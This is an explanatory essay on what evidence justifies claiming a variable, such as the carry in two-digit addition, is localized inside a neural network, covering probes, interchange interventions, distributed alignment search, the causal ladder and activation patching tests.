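# Evidence standards for claiming a variable has been localized inside a neural network

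## What it means to locate a variable inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers in the field often report that a network stores or computes a particular quantity at a particular place. For example, a person who adds 17 and 25 on paper adds 7 and 5, writes down the 2 and carries a 1 into the tens column. A language model that completes "17+25=" with "42" may or may not do something similar. A researcher who reports that the model computes the carried 1, and says where, claims to have localized a variable. The variable is a quantity in a proposed account of how the network solves the task, and the claim matches it with a place among the numbers that the network computes along the way.

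People want to locate variables inside a network because the same behavior can have very different causes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend on a concept of toxicity, or on something that merely tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. A model of the first kind is much more likely to behave sensibly on new requests, but a list of past refusals may not be enough to tell which kind a model is.

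### The places where a variable could be

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its activations. The whole list is called an activation vector, and each entry is a neuron. Activations change with the prompt, while the weights, which are set during training, stay the same.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector for each token at each layer. Attention heads move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons process each position on its own. Both add their results to the token's existing vector. The residual stream is the running total of the token's initial vector and everything these components have added to it, so "the residual stream after layer 9, at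 the last token" refers to exactly one vector. In BERT-base, a small, older language model with 12 layers, that vector has 768 entries.

Specifying a whole activation vector is often too coarse, because one vector encodes many things at once. Specifying single neurons also tends to fail. Mueller and colleagues explain that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things (their hypothetical example responds to capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers), and one concept often spreads over many neurons. So researchers also look at directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and at subspaces, which several directions span together. If the activation vector is a point in a 768-dimensional space, a subspace is a flat slice through that space, and it need not line up with the neurons. A variable's full location, called its site, therefore consists of a layer, a token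 position and, where relevant, a subspace. Because there are infinitely many subspaces to test, much of the evidence in this area comes from automated search.

### Readable, influential, used

Papers tend to conflate the claims that an observer can read the variable from the activation at a site, that changing the activation changes the output, and, most strongly, that the network uses the activation as that variable.

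The usual test of readability is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts the variable from the activation vector. If a probe can use the vector for the last token of "17+25=" to predict whether the sum has a carry, and can do the same for sums it never saw in training, the carry is decodable there. But this doesn't show that the network computed the carry. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) lists reasons other than learning for high probe accuracy, including the capacity of the probe itself and information already present in the input. For example, if the vector merely stores the digits 7 and 5, each on its own linear scale, even a linear probe could work out the carry, because a carry is a threshold on their sum. Probes can also succeed by memorizing which words appeared. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes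 the standard check for this, a control task in which the experimenter gives word types random labels and tests whether the probe learns those as well.

Even a probe that reads information actually present in an activation doesn't show whether later computation depends on that information. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, tests this by finding the direction a probe relies on, deleting it from the activation and measuring the effect on the network's behavior. According to the summary in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information.

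Probe accuracy and causal effect can differ in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count the objects in a picture. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens' activations flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them. A researcher using only probes would therefore have located the count in the final layer and missed the middle layers, where the object tokens affected the prediction.

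Influence on the output is better evidence, but it is also easy to find. Setting an entire layer to zero will probably ruin the answer to 17+25, and it will also ruin the answer to nearly everything else, so the failure doesn't show that the layer represents the carry. The vision study acknowledges that its own method, replacing activations, reveals which tokens affect the prediction but not whether they carry reliable information about the task or only pass along some intermediate signal.

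The claim that a network uses a site *as the carry* predicts how the output will change when the site is altered. If the site is set to the state it takes when there is no carry, the network should answer as if there were no carry, with the rest of the sum unchanged. *PLOT* (2026) says that a network realizes an abstract variable only if interventions on the variable can be matched by interventions at internal sites. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in this very case had something been different). Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. Probe accuracy is only an association, so it does not establish that the network uses the site as the carry, which is a claim on a higher rung.

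### The carry example, step by step

"As if there were no carry" needs a precise meaning, and a causal model supplies it. A causal model is the proposed account of the task written as a small algorithm whose variables can be set by hand. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, write down the schoolbook procedure for adding two numbers of two digits each. Call the digits of the first number X₁₀ and X₁ (tens and ones) and those of the second Y₁₀ and Y₁. Then:

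- carry = 1 if X₁ + Y₁ is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise
- leading part of the answer = X₁₀ + Y₁₀ + carry
- last digit of the answer = the remainder of X₁ + Y₁ after division by 10

The text of *MIB* (2025) gives the condition for a carry as a sum "greater than 10", which must be a mistake, because 3 + 7 equals 10 and also produces a carry.

For 17+25, the causal model computes a carry of 1, a leading part of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and a last digit of 2, so it outputs 42. Setting the carry to 0 and changing nothing else lowers the leading part to 3 and leaves the last digit at 2, so the model outputs 32. This wrong answer is a useful prediction about the network because a network that adds well would be unlikely to output 32 for 17+25 otherwise.

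Setting the carry to 0 is easy in the algorithm, but in the network nobody knows in advance which activation values mean "no carry". An interchange intervention gets around this by copying the values from the network's run on a second prompt. The prompt under study, here 17+25, is the base input. The second prompt, here 30+47, is the source input, which some papers call the counterfactual input. Its ones digits add up to 7, so it produces no carry.

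1. Run the causal model on the source and note the carry: 0.
2. Run the causal model on the base with the carry overwritten by that 0. It outputs 32, which is the prediction.
3. Run the network on "30+47=" and save the activation at the proposed site. In the benchmark's illustration the site is two coordinates of the residual stream at the token of the second number.
4. Run the network on "17+25=", overwrite the site with the saved values when the computation reaches it, and let the remaining layers carry on from there.
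5. See whether the network answers 32.

Only an answer of 32 fits the hypothesis that the site holds the carry and nothing else that affects the answer. If the network still outputs 42, the swap changed nothing that mattered for this answer. An answer of 77 suggests that the swap transferred the source's entire result, which can easily happen late in the network at the last token. An answer of 64 is 17+47, so the site probably held the second number. If the answer is 37, the swap seems to have transferred the source's last digit along with the carry.

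A single matching output does not prove much. A post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network starts by adding the first two. The base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. If one of the network's hidden states holds the first partial sum, then copying that state from the source run to the base run should replace 1 + 3 with 4 + 5 and change the output from 9 to 14. The post calls an output of 14 "a piece of evidence". Showing that the state plays the role of the partial sum requires agreement on all inputs.

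### From single swaps to a score

Researchers therefore repeat the experiment over many pairs of prompts and count. The result is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,H_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b) \;=\; N_{\Pi\leftarrow \Pi(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

D is the set of pairs, each with a base b and a source s. H is the causal model and N is the network. The left side of the equation inside the brackets is the causal model's output on the base when its variable V is set to the value it takes on the source. The right side is the network's output on the base when the site Π is set to the activation it takes on the source. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, so an IIA of 0.8 means that the network's output matches the causal model's on 80% of the pairs.

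The formula can give credit to a site that has no influence on the network's answer. When *MIB* pairs sums at random, base and source have the same carry about half the time. The predicted answer is then the ordinary one, which the network would give even if the site had no influence. The score also depends on which pairs are in D. The benchmark keeps only pairs on which the network answers the unaltered prompts correctly, so its scores describe the network only when it succeeds.

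If the match is perfect, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, roughly a faithful simplification of what the network does. Papers differ on which cases the match must cover. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines causal abstraction over every input and every intervention on the network's internal variables. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama adds, defines it over a given dataset of pairs. An IIA of 100% on a sample establishes causal abstraction under the second definition but is only evidence for it under the first. Geiger and colleagues do not expect perfect abstraction from networks trained on complex real tasks, and they treat IIA as a measure of how closely the causal model approximates the network.

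The score also differs from ordinary accuracy. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, a network can solve its task flawlessly and still have an imperfect IIA, either because it found a different good solution from the one in the causal model or because the researcher looked in the wrong place.

### Searching for the subspace

The wrong location for a variable can be very close to the right one. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get the values of two hidden neurons, adds those values, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive. This gives the correct answer for all four input pairs.

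One hypothesis is that the first neuron holds the first input. The base input (0, 1) gives hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and the source input (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. If the hypothesis is right, copying the first neuron's value from source to base should change the output from "false" to "true". But the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is still "false". The hypothesis fails only because of the choice of axes. Rotating the hidden vectors back by 20 degrees makes their coordinates the two inputs again. Copying the first of these coordinates from source to base and rotating forward gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum less 1.8 is 0.08, so the output is "true".

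Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, uses training to find the rotation in a real network, where it isn't known in advance.

1. Choose a layer and a token position, and choose how many coordinates, k, the variable may occupy. Standard DAS has no way of finding k for itself, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) points out that researchers must search over it manually.
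2. Start from a random orthogonal matrix R. An orthogonal matrix turns the space without stretching it, so nothing in the vector gets lost and the inverse matrix undoes the turn exactly.
3. For each training pair, rotate the base activation and the source activation, replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotate the mixture back and let the network finish its run.
4. Compare the network's output with the one that the causal model predicts for that swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout.
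5. Fix R and compute the IIA on new pairs.

In symbols, the vector that goes back into the network at step 3 is

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big(P_{\text{keep}}\,R\,h_{b} + P_{\text{swap}}\,R\,h_{s}\big)$$

where h_b and h_s are the activations on base and source, P_swap selects the k coordinates that change hands and P_keep selects the others.

The gain over swapping neurons can be large. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to look at four objects and decide whether the first two stand in the same relation as the last two, that is, whether both pairs are equal or both unequal. The natural causal model has two intermediate variables, "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal". A brute-force search over groups of neurons in the first layer got no further than an IIA of 0.60. DAS reached 1.00 in the same layer. (Both figures come from the pairs used to find the alignment, so step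 5 is missing here.)

The rotation in DAS is an alignment map (many papers call it a "featurizer"), an invertible function that re-expresses the activation vector so that some of its coordinates can be matched to a variable. The simplest map leaves the vector unchanged, and the researcher swaps all of it, which is called whole-state patching. This involves no training, so the result can't be a product of optimization, but it moves everything at the site together, including both the 47 and the carry. DAS can separate variables, but it does so by optimizing nearly the same quantity that the researcher then uses to score it. *MIB* calls it unsurprising that DAS scores best, since DAS is the only method it compares that learns its features from the causal model. The risk that training produces the result is greater with more flexible, non-linear maps, and Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025)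 warn in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that these may find variables that are not in the network at all.

### How this differs from finding a circuit

Related research looks for circuits. A circuit is a set of components, typically attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons, together with the connections between them, that produces a whole behavior from input to output. The benchmark has separate tracks for finding circuits and finding variables, with different tests for success. To test a circuit, the experimenter replaces the activations outside it with activations from another prompt, and the network's predictions should hardly change. The test for a variable instead replaces the activations at its proposed site, and the predictions should change exactly as the causal model implies.

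Researchers can also identify a circuit without knowing what its parts compute. For Llama-3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, *MIB* reports arithmetic circuits that behave practically the same as the full model. Averaged over addition and subtraction, the best method's distance from the full model's behavior is 0.00, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen circuits. Yet the benchmark found only faint signs of a carry variable in the same model. Researchers can therefore know quite well which components do the adding without knowing whether any of them computes a carry.

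The two can also build on each other. In a much-studied task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Earlier circuit work had identified four attention heads that steer the model away from repeating "John", and had found that they carry two signals, the subject's name and its position in the sentence. The benchmark started from these heads and tested where each signal is located. The best assignment of signals to whole heads put position in three heads and the name in the fourth, but subspaces within the heads separated the two signals even better.

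### What a high score leaves open

The paper that introduced DAS contains a good example of a perfect score with an unwelcome explanation. Geiger and colleagues took a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car, because "taxi" entails "car". Negation reverses the direction of the inference. The causal model has a variable for whether one word entails the other, and DAS found a subspace in layer 9 with an IIA of 100% for that variable, so the entailment relation counts as localized if the score is the only standard.

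They then trained a second rotation *inside* the subspace they had found, to see whether part of it held just the identity of one of the words. It did, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so the apparent representation of entailment was actually a record of the two words. The same test on the "first pair is equal" variable from the four-object task scored about 0.5, which is chance, so it did not undermine the claim that the network represents an abstract relation in that task.

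IIA missed this because the output of the sentence task depends on the two words only through their entailment relation, so swapping the words always gives the same answer as swapping the relation. The addition task avoids this problem. If a site held the two ones digits instead of the carry, the swap would also bring over the source's last digit, and 17+25 would come out as 37 instead of 32. But that depends on the task and the choice of prompts, and it rules out only this one alternative. A swap might also put the network into a state that no prompt ever produces, and get the right answer by a route that ordinary sums never take. Or the search may have been powerful enough to find some way to control the output in almost any network, trained or not. So when IIA is high, researchers have to ask what could have produced it other than the network using that site as that variable.

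## Stating the claim and choosing the prompt pairs

A researcher can deal with some rival explanations of a high IIA before running any experiment, by writing the claim down precisely and choosing prompts on which the rivals predict different outputs. "Llama represents the carry in its middle layers" is too vague for this. It doesn't specify any prompts, and no particular output would contradict it. A testable version has five parts (the layer and the number of dimensions here are invented):

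- Variable: the carry from the ones column, which is 0 or 1.
- Site: a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream after layer 15, at the token of the second number.
- Prompt population: sums of two two-digit numbers, written like "17+25=", that the network answers correctly.
- Intervention: an interchange intervention that copies this subspace from the source run to the base run.
- Predicted output: the base's answer with the same last digit, and with its leading part one higher or lower if the two prompts have different carries.

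If we replace the subspace's activations on 17+25 with those from 30+47 and the network still answers 42, or answers 77, that pair counts against the claim.

### What the evidence can identify

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which applies Pearl's causal ladder to interpretability, recommends stating claims in terms from causal inference. One such term is the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed exactly. For the carry claim, the estimand is the IIA over all pairs in the prompt population, and the IIA on a sample of pairs estimates it. A probe's accuracy estimates a different quantity.

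The intervention class is the set of manipulations the claim covers, such as copying a subspace's activations from another run, setting them to zero, or adding a vector to them. One of these manipulations may have an effect that the others don't.

An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't tell apart. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized. Looking at the filings and weighing them won't reveal which is which, but a magnet will. An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value for all hypotheses within a class and different values for different classes, so a researcher who measures it learns which class contains the right hypothesis, but not which hypothesis that is.

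The addition pairs in *MIB* show how easily two hypotheses end up in the same class. Half of the pairs are random, and the other half keep most of the sum fixed so that the swap is less likely to have side effects. In one published example, the base is 17+75 and the source is 11+71. Removing the carry from the base changes the answer from 92 to 82. But 11+71 is also 82, so a site that held only the source's finished answer would produce the same output. Both hypotheses also predict 81 for another published example, 27+64 and 21+60. If all the constructed pairs follow this pattern, a site that holds only the finished answer will score about 50% overall. A pair like 17+25 and 30+47 separates the hypotheses, because the output would be 32 if the site held the carry and 77 if it held the finished answer.

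Some equivalence classes are harmless. For example, rotating the axes inside a two-dimensional subspace doesn't change the effect of swapping the whole subspace. The experiment therefore can't establish what either axis means, but the carry claim doesn't depend on that.

### What each kind of evidence permits

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs of the ladder with a model that refuses some requests. If the activations at a layer predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, she can say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions she tested. That result doesn't justify calling the layer *the* refusal mechanism, or assuming that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Counterfactual evidence supports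 a claim about a single run, such as that a particular change to the activations would have caused a refusal on a jailbreak that succeeded, but the claim doesn't extend to other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues place DAS on the intervention rung, even though counterfactuals motivated the method. Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual has three steps: infer the unobserved factors behind the actual run, change the variable, and compute the result with those factors held fixed. Patching performs only the second step. It isn't obvious how much this matters for a neural network. A network that always outputs its most probable token is deterministic, and the experimenter can record and rerun all of it, so there may be no unobserved factors to infer. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers as open.

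They also measured how often papers word their claims more strongly than their methods support. Language models, with some human checking, assigned rungs to 186 claims from 50 papers, and 53.5% of the claims had wording on a higher rung than the method. I would treat this number with caution, as they do. The scale puts "encodes", "represents" and even "the circuit" on the counterfactual rung, and hedges such as "may encode" don't lower the rating. Reclassifying the claims whose gap came only from conventional phrasing reduced the figure to 47%. The seven language models that repeated the ratings agreed only moderately about the wording (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). So about half of these claims may be worded more strongly than the evidence supports, but that doesn't mean half of the findings are wrong.

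### From "changes the output" to "here and nowhere else"

Between the weakest causal claim about a site and the strongest there are several steps, and each needs its own tests.

1. "Intervening here changes the output." Any replacement or ablation that changes the answers on the tested prompts is enough.
2. "Intervening here has the effect that changing the carry would have." This needs interchange interventions whose outputs match the causal model, on pairs where the predicted answer differs from the ordinary one.
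3. "The site holds the carry, rather than something that accompanies it." The pairs must separate the carry from its rivals, and the swap must leave other variables as they were.
4. "The network uses the site as the carry when nobody intervenes." The intervention must keep the network in states that ordinary prompts produce. The result must also be better than that of a matched null (a comparison direction made in the same way that carries no information about the carry), and better than the same analysis achieves in an untrained network.
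5. "It does this for sums in general." The result must hold for prompts that played no part in finding the site, including different wordings.
6. "It needs the site to do this." Ablating the site must remove the effect of the carry on the answer.
7. "The network computes the carry here and nowhere else." The researcher must search for other sites that do the same job and find none.

A successful swap after layer 15 does not establish "computes here", because the residual stream passes information forward and layer 12 may have computed the carry. To credit layer 15 with the computation, a researcher would have to show that the carry is absent from the earlier layers. "Nowhere else" is probably false if taken literally, because the same information usually remains in the stream for at least another layer. Joshi and colleagues therefore define uniqueness relative to a stated equivalence. For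 example, one could count the same information at successive layers of one token as a single site, and then ask whether there are any others.

Claiming that the result holds for "sums in general" raises the question of transportability, the term in causal inference for whether a causal relationship found in one setting remains valid in another. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. A vector that makes a model more honest on one set of prompts may not work on other prompts, on other models, or in deployment. Researchers who extend a result to a new setting need to explain what differs between the settings and why the difference doesn't matter. In the carry example, even the site may not exist in another model. Llama-3.1 reads a two-digit number as one token while Gemma-2 splits it into digits,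 so "the token of the second number" doesn't refer to anything in Gemma-2. *MIB* suggests this difference as the likely reason its carry results were at chance for Gemma-2 but showed faint signs of success for Llama-3.1.

### What published criteria demand

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they claim that a brain region represents something, for example that the fusiform face area represents faces. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence for such claims into four kinds. A neural response is sensitive to a feature if it carries information about that feature. It is specific if it varies mostly when that feature varies, and invariant if changes in other features, such as the lighting on a face, do not affect it. The response is functional if the rest of the brain uses it.

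Sensitivity has a simple formula. Let s be the feature and r the response. The entropy H(s) is the uncertainty about s, and the mutual information I(s;r) is the amount by which knowing r reduces that uncertainty. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}$$

Specificity is the share of the response's variability that the feature explains, so the denominator becomes H(r). Sensitivity and specificity can differ widely. Suppose a site stores both ones digits exactly, and all 100 combinations of digits are equally common. The digits determine whether there is a carry, so sensitivity is 1. But the carry has only 0.99 bits of entropy and the pair of digits has 6.64, so specificity is about 0.15.

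The word "specificity" causes confusion here because it has more than one definition. In work on interventions, it usually means that an intervention changes the named variable and leaves the others alone. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), which studies whether a model's explanation of its answer uses what caused the answer, defines it as the effect of an intervention minus the effect of a matched null. A network site could score well under one definition and badly under the other.

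| Requirement | Joshi and colleagues | Eftekharizadeh | *MIB* | Pohl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The variable is readable at the site | Supports "decodable" only | Weakest of three properties | Not scored | Sensitivity |
| The site affects later processing | Needs an intervention | Effect must exceed a matched null's | Outputs must match the causal model's | Functionality |
| The site holds this variable and not a correlated one | Several sets of contrasting examples | Contrast must identify the named variable | Pairs on which the variables predict different outputs | Specificity and invariance |
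| The result holds on other prompts | Transportability | One analysis of a held-out test set | Private test set | Invariance, in part |
| No other site does the same job | Needed for "the" mechanism | Outside the claim | Not scored | Outside the four kinds |

All four distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses. They differ most on uniqueness, which matters to Joshi and colleagues because they care how readers interpret "the mechanism". The neuroscientists, Pohl and colleagues, state that they don't rank some combinations of the four items on their list as stronger evidence than others.

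### Pairs that separate rival variables

Pohl and colleagues use apples to illustrate the danger of correlated features. An experimenter looks for a brain response that represents ripeness, but uses a variety that tends to be red when ripe and is green when unripe. A response to color will then look like a response to ripeness. The experimenter can separate the two by using a variety that can be both ripe and green.

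*MIB* does the equivalent for multiple-choice questions. Its causal model first determines the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter at that position. Position and letter are therefore separate variables, although in an ordinary quiz the fourth option is always D. In the example below, the base prompt states that salmon meat is pink, asks for its color and offers A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. pink, so the correct answer is D. The sources ask the same question with different options, and the last three columns show what the network should answer on the base prompt after the swap.

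| Options in the source | Source's answer | Site holds position | Site holds letter | Site has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. gray, B. black, C. pink, D. white | C | C | C | D |
| E. gray, Z. black, F. white, L. pink | L | D | L | D |
| E. gray, Z. black, F. pink, L. white | F | C | F | D |

Moving the answer without changing the letters can't separate position from letter. Changing only the letters can't separate position from no effect at all. When both change, a site that holds the position makes the network choose the base's third letter, C, while a site that holds the letter makes it answer F, which isn't even among the base's options. The benchmark uses all three kinds of pair and averages over them. If they count equally, a site with no effect gets a third of the marks for position, and so does a site that holds the letter. It would be better to report the last kind separately.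 (DAS does separate the two variables in many layers.)

These more informative pairs are also harder for some models. Qwen-2.5, with half a billion parameters, answers 100% of the original questions correctly but only 60% when both the position and the letters change. Gemma-2 drops from 100% to 74%, while Llama-3.1 shows no such drop. The benchmark discards pairs if the model gets either prompt wrong, so among questions with unusual letters, its conclusions about Qwen-2.5 cover only those the model answers correctly. The claim should include this restriction when it defines the prompt population.

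Even the best pair in the table fails to separate some rivals. Both prompts begin with the same question, so "the third option" and "the token this many places from the start" refer to the same position. A source with a longer question would separate them. Some rival of this sort always remains, which is why Joshi and colleagues argue that a label applies to a feature together with the set of examples used to test it. If honest answers in that set also tend to be formal, then "honesty" and "formality" fit the feature equally well. Eftekharizadeh reports a similar problem with the one result that passed the study's main test. The contrast changed which answer a misleading hint named, but also whether the hint agreed with the model's answer.

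### Who gets to choose the site

The researcher also has to choose a layer and a token position. *MIB* scores interventions at every layer and a few hand-picked token positions, then reports the best layer's score and the average over layers. For the carry variable in Llama-3.1, DAS scores 66% at the best layer and 52% on average. A variable that exists in only a few layers should score badly in the others, so this gap isn't in itself a sign of cherry-picking.

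Eftekharizadeh rejects selecting the layer where an intervention works, because it's then no surprise that the intervention works there. Instead, the researcher uses a separate development set to choose the site by a representational criterion, such as how well the variable can be read from it. She freezes the choice before seeing the outcome of any intervention, and analyzes the test set once. If the test fails, she can't switch methods and try again, or strengthen the intervention until the output changes. A failure supports only the conclusion "not established", since the network might use the variable by some other route.

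This protects against false positives, but it can also select the wrong site. Eftekharizadeh notes that a hint is trivially readable early in the network because its words are in the prompt. Choosing by readability therefore favors layers near the input, where the network may have done little with the words yet. A readable site can also be the wrong one late in a network, as in the final layer of the vision transformers that count objects.

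Part of the disagreement is about purpose. The benchmark compares methods for finding variables, so it measures how well they search, and it scores submitted sites on a test set hidden from submitters. Eftekharizadeh wants to know whether a particular claim of causal use survives an attempt to refute it. Both require data that played no part in choosing the site. With such data, I don't see a strong objection to searching by intervention score, provided that the same search is run for the matched null. The carry's best score across 32 layers should be compared with the null's best score across 32 layers, not with the null's score at one layer.

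### Is practical usefulness enough?

One might doubt that this precision is necessary. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and colleagues, argues for judging the work by its results. In Joshi and colleagues' summary, researchers should choose proxy tasks on which success would mean progress toward their ultimate goal, and measure behavior on those tasks. On this view, if editing a subspace reliably corrects a model's sums, whether the subspace really holds the carry matters little. Interpretability research has produced practical results. Steering vectors can make models refuse requests, and concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve.

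Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy but fail on the real goal, which is again the problem of identification. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when the question is paraphrased, and probes that fail on data unlike their training data. They accept that practical success may be enough for exploration, but not for deployment where safety is at stake, because people then need to know when a method will stop working.

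The reply is strongest against someone who wants to rely on a method beyond the conditions they have tested. A pragmatist can answer that the remedy is more testing, and Joshi and colleagues concede that extensive robustness testing partly addresses the problem. They also say that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can predict in advance which changes in conditions will cause failures. The precision they require depends on the purpose. A classifier that only flags sums with a carry can work with any invertible linear transformation of the activations. Steering may need only the right subspace, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires finding the individual elements within that subspace.

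## Testing sufficiency and necessity

A site is sufficient for the carry if putting a carry there makes the network answer as though the sum had one. It is necessary if the network can't use the carry without that site. Both tests swap activations between two prompts but differ in which prompt the network is running during the swap.

Adding 17+25 requires a carry, while adding 13+25 doesn't. To test sufficiency, the researcher runs the network on 13+25 and overwrites the site with its activation from 17+25. The inserted carry should change the answer from 38 to 48. To test necessity, she runs the network on 17+25 and overwrites the site with its activation from 13+25. If the network has no other access to the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

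Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the sufficiency test "denoising" and the necessity test "noising", because they think of the prompt that shows the behavior as clean and the other prompt as corrupted. Neither test requires adding noise. A researcher can also test necessity without a second prompt by setting the site to zero or to its average over many prompts, although the replacement value can change the result.

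Sufficiency and necessity are both relative to the rest of the network. A site that is sufficient for the carry restores the carry's effect while all the other components process the other prompt as usual, but it doesn't add numbers by itself.

### Why the two tests disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that passing one of the two tests doesn't imply passing the other. In their example, components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. To apply this to addition, suppose A and B each hold 1 when there is a carry and 0 otherwise. In an OR network, C passes on a carry if at least one of them holds 1, while in an AND network both must.

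| Run | A | B | C in the OR network | C in the AND network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with a carry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with A's carry removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum without a carry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a carry restored at A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR network, removing the carry from A does nothing because B still holds it, while restoring it at A is enough to bring back the whole effect. In the AND network, removing it from A destroys the effect, and restoring it at A alone achieves nothing. A researcher who relied on removal would conclude that the OR network ignores A, and one who relied on restoring would conclude the same about the AND network. Both would be wrong. (In the guide's own description of the OR case, the word "denoising" twice appears where "noising" must be meant.)

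So when a test has no effect, it's risky to infer that the information is somewhere else. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, states that if patching doesn't change the output, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". The AND network is a counterexample, since A does hold the carry there.

The disagreement also affects interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Suppose a researcher swaps only A in the OR network, using pairs of prompts with different carries. Every swap that adds a carry gives the predicted answer, and every swap that removes one fails. If the pairs run equally often in both directions, the IIA is 50%. The AND network also scores 50%, but there the swaps that remove a carry are the ones that succeed. On randomly chosen pairs, half of which have the same carry, both networks would score 75%. Reporting the accuracy for each direction separately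 would distinguish the two networks without extra experiments. The best layer's score of 66% for the carry in Llama-3.1 could reflect such a split, though it could equally reflect a poor match in both directions.

Components that work in sequence pose a different problem. In another made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". Replacing either word, the head's output, or the neuron's output with its counterpart from a prompt of random words breaks the behavior. But only the neuron's output can restore the behavior when copied alone into the random prompt, because its activation on the original prompt already reflects the earlier steps. A sufficiency test can therefore favor a late site that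 only passes along what earlier sites computed.

The choice of prompts can change this conclusion too. If the contrasting prompt replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head's output should be enough, because "Peace" is still there. More generally, Heimersheim and Nanda expect restoring to be more sensitive, and removing less sensitive, when the prompts differ in fewer respects.

### Backups and self-repair

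Something like the OR network exists in real language models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. They identified three attention heads, called name movers, that attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. The evidence for this role was good. When they simulated each head attending to a single name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

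Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about three unrelated people. The logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for "Mary" and "John", fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They picked out the eight heads with the most direct influence after the removal and called them backup name movers. On ordinary prompts, four of these eight behaved much like name movers. The others did different things, such as attending equally to both names.

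*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) repeated the removal and found that the gap fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. The difference from 5% may come from the prompts or the ablation method. Removing the eight backups as well caused 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each head alone. Tests on one head at a time therefore understate what the heads do together.

For two components, the size of this discrepancy has a simple formula. Let E be the damage from removing a component or a set of components. The interaction between A and B is

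$$I_{AB} = E(\{A,B\}) - E(\{A\}) - E(\{B\})$$

In the OR network, removing either component alone does no damage and removing both does full damage, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. In the AND network, removing either or both does full damage, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive interaction is a sign that one component can stand in for the other.

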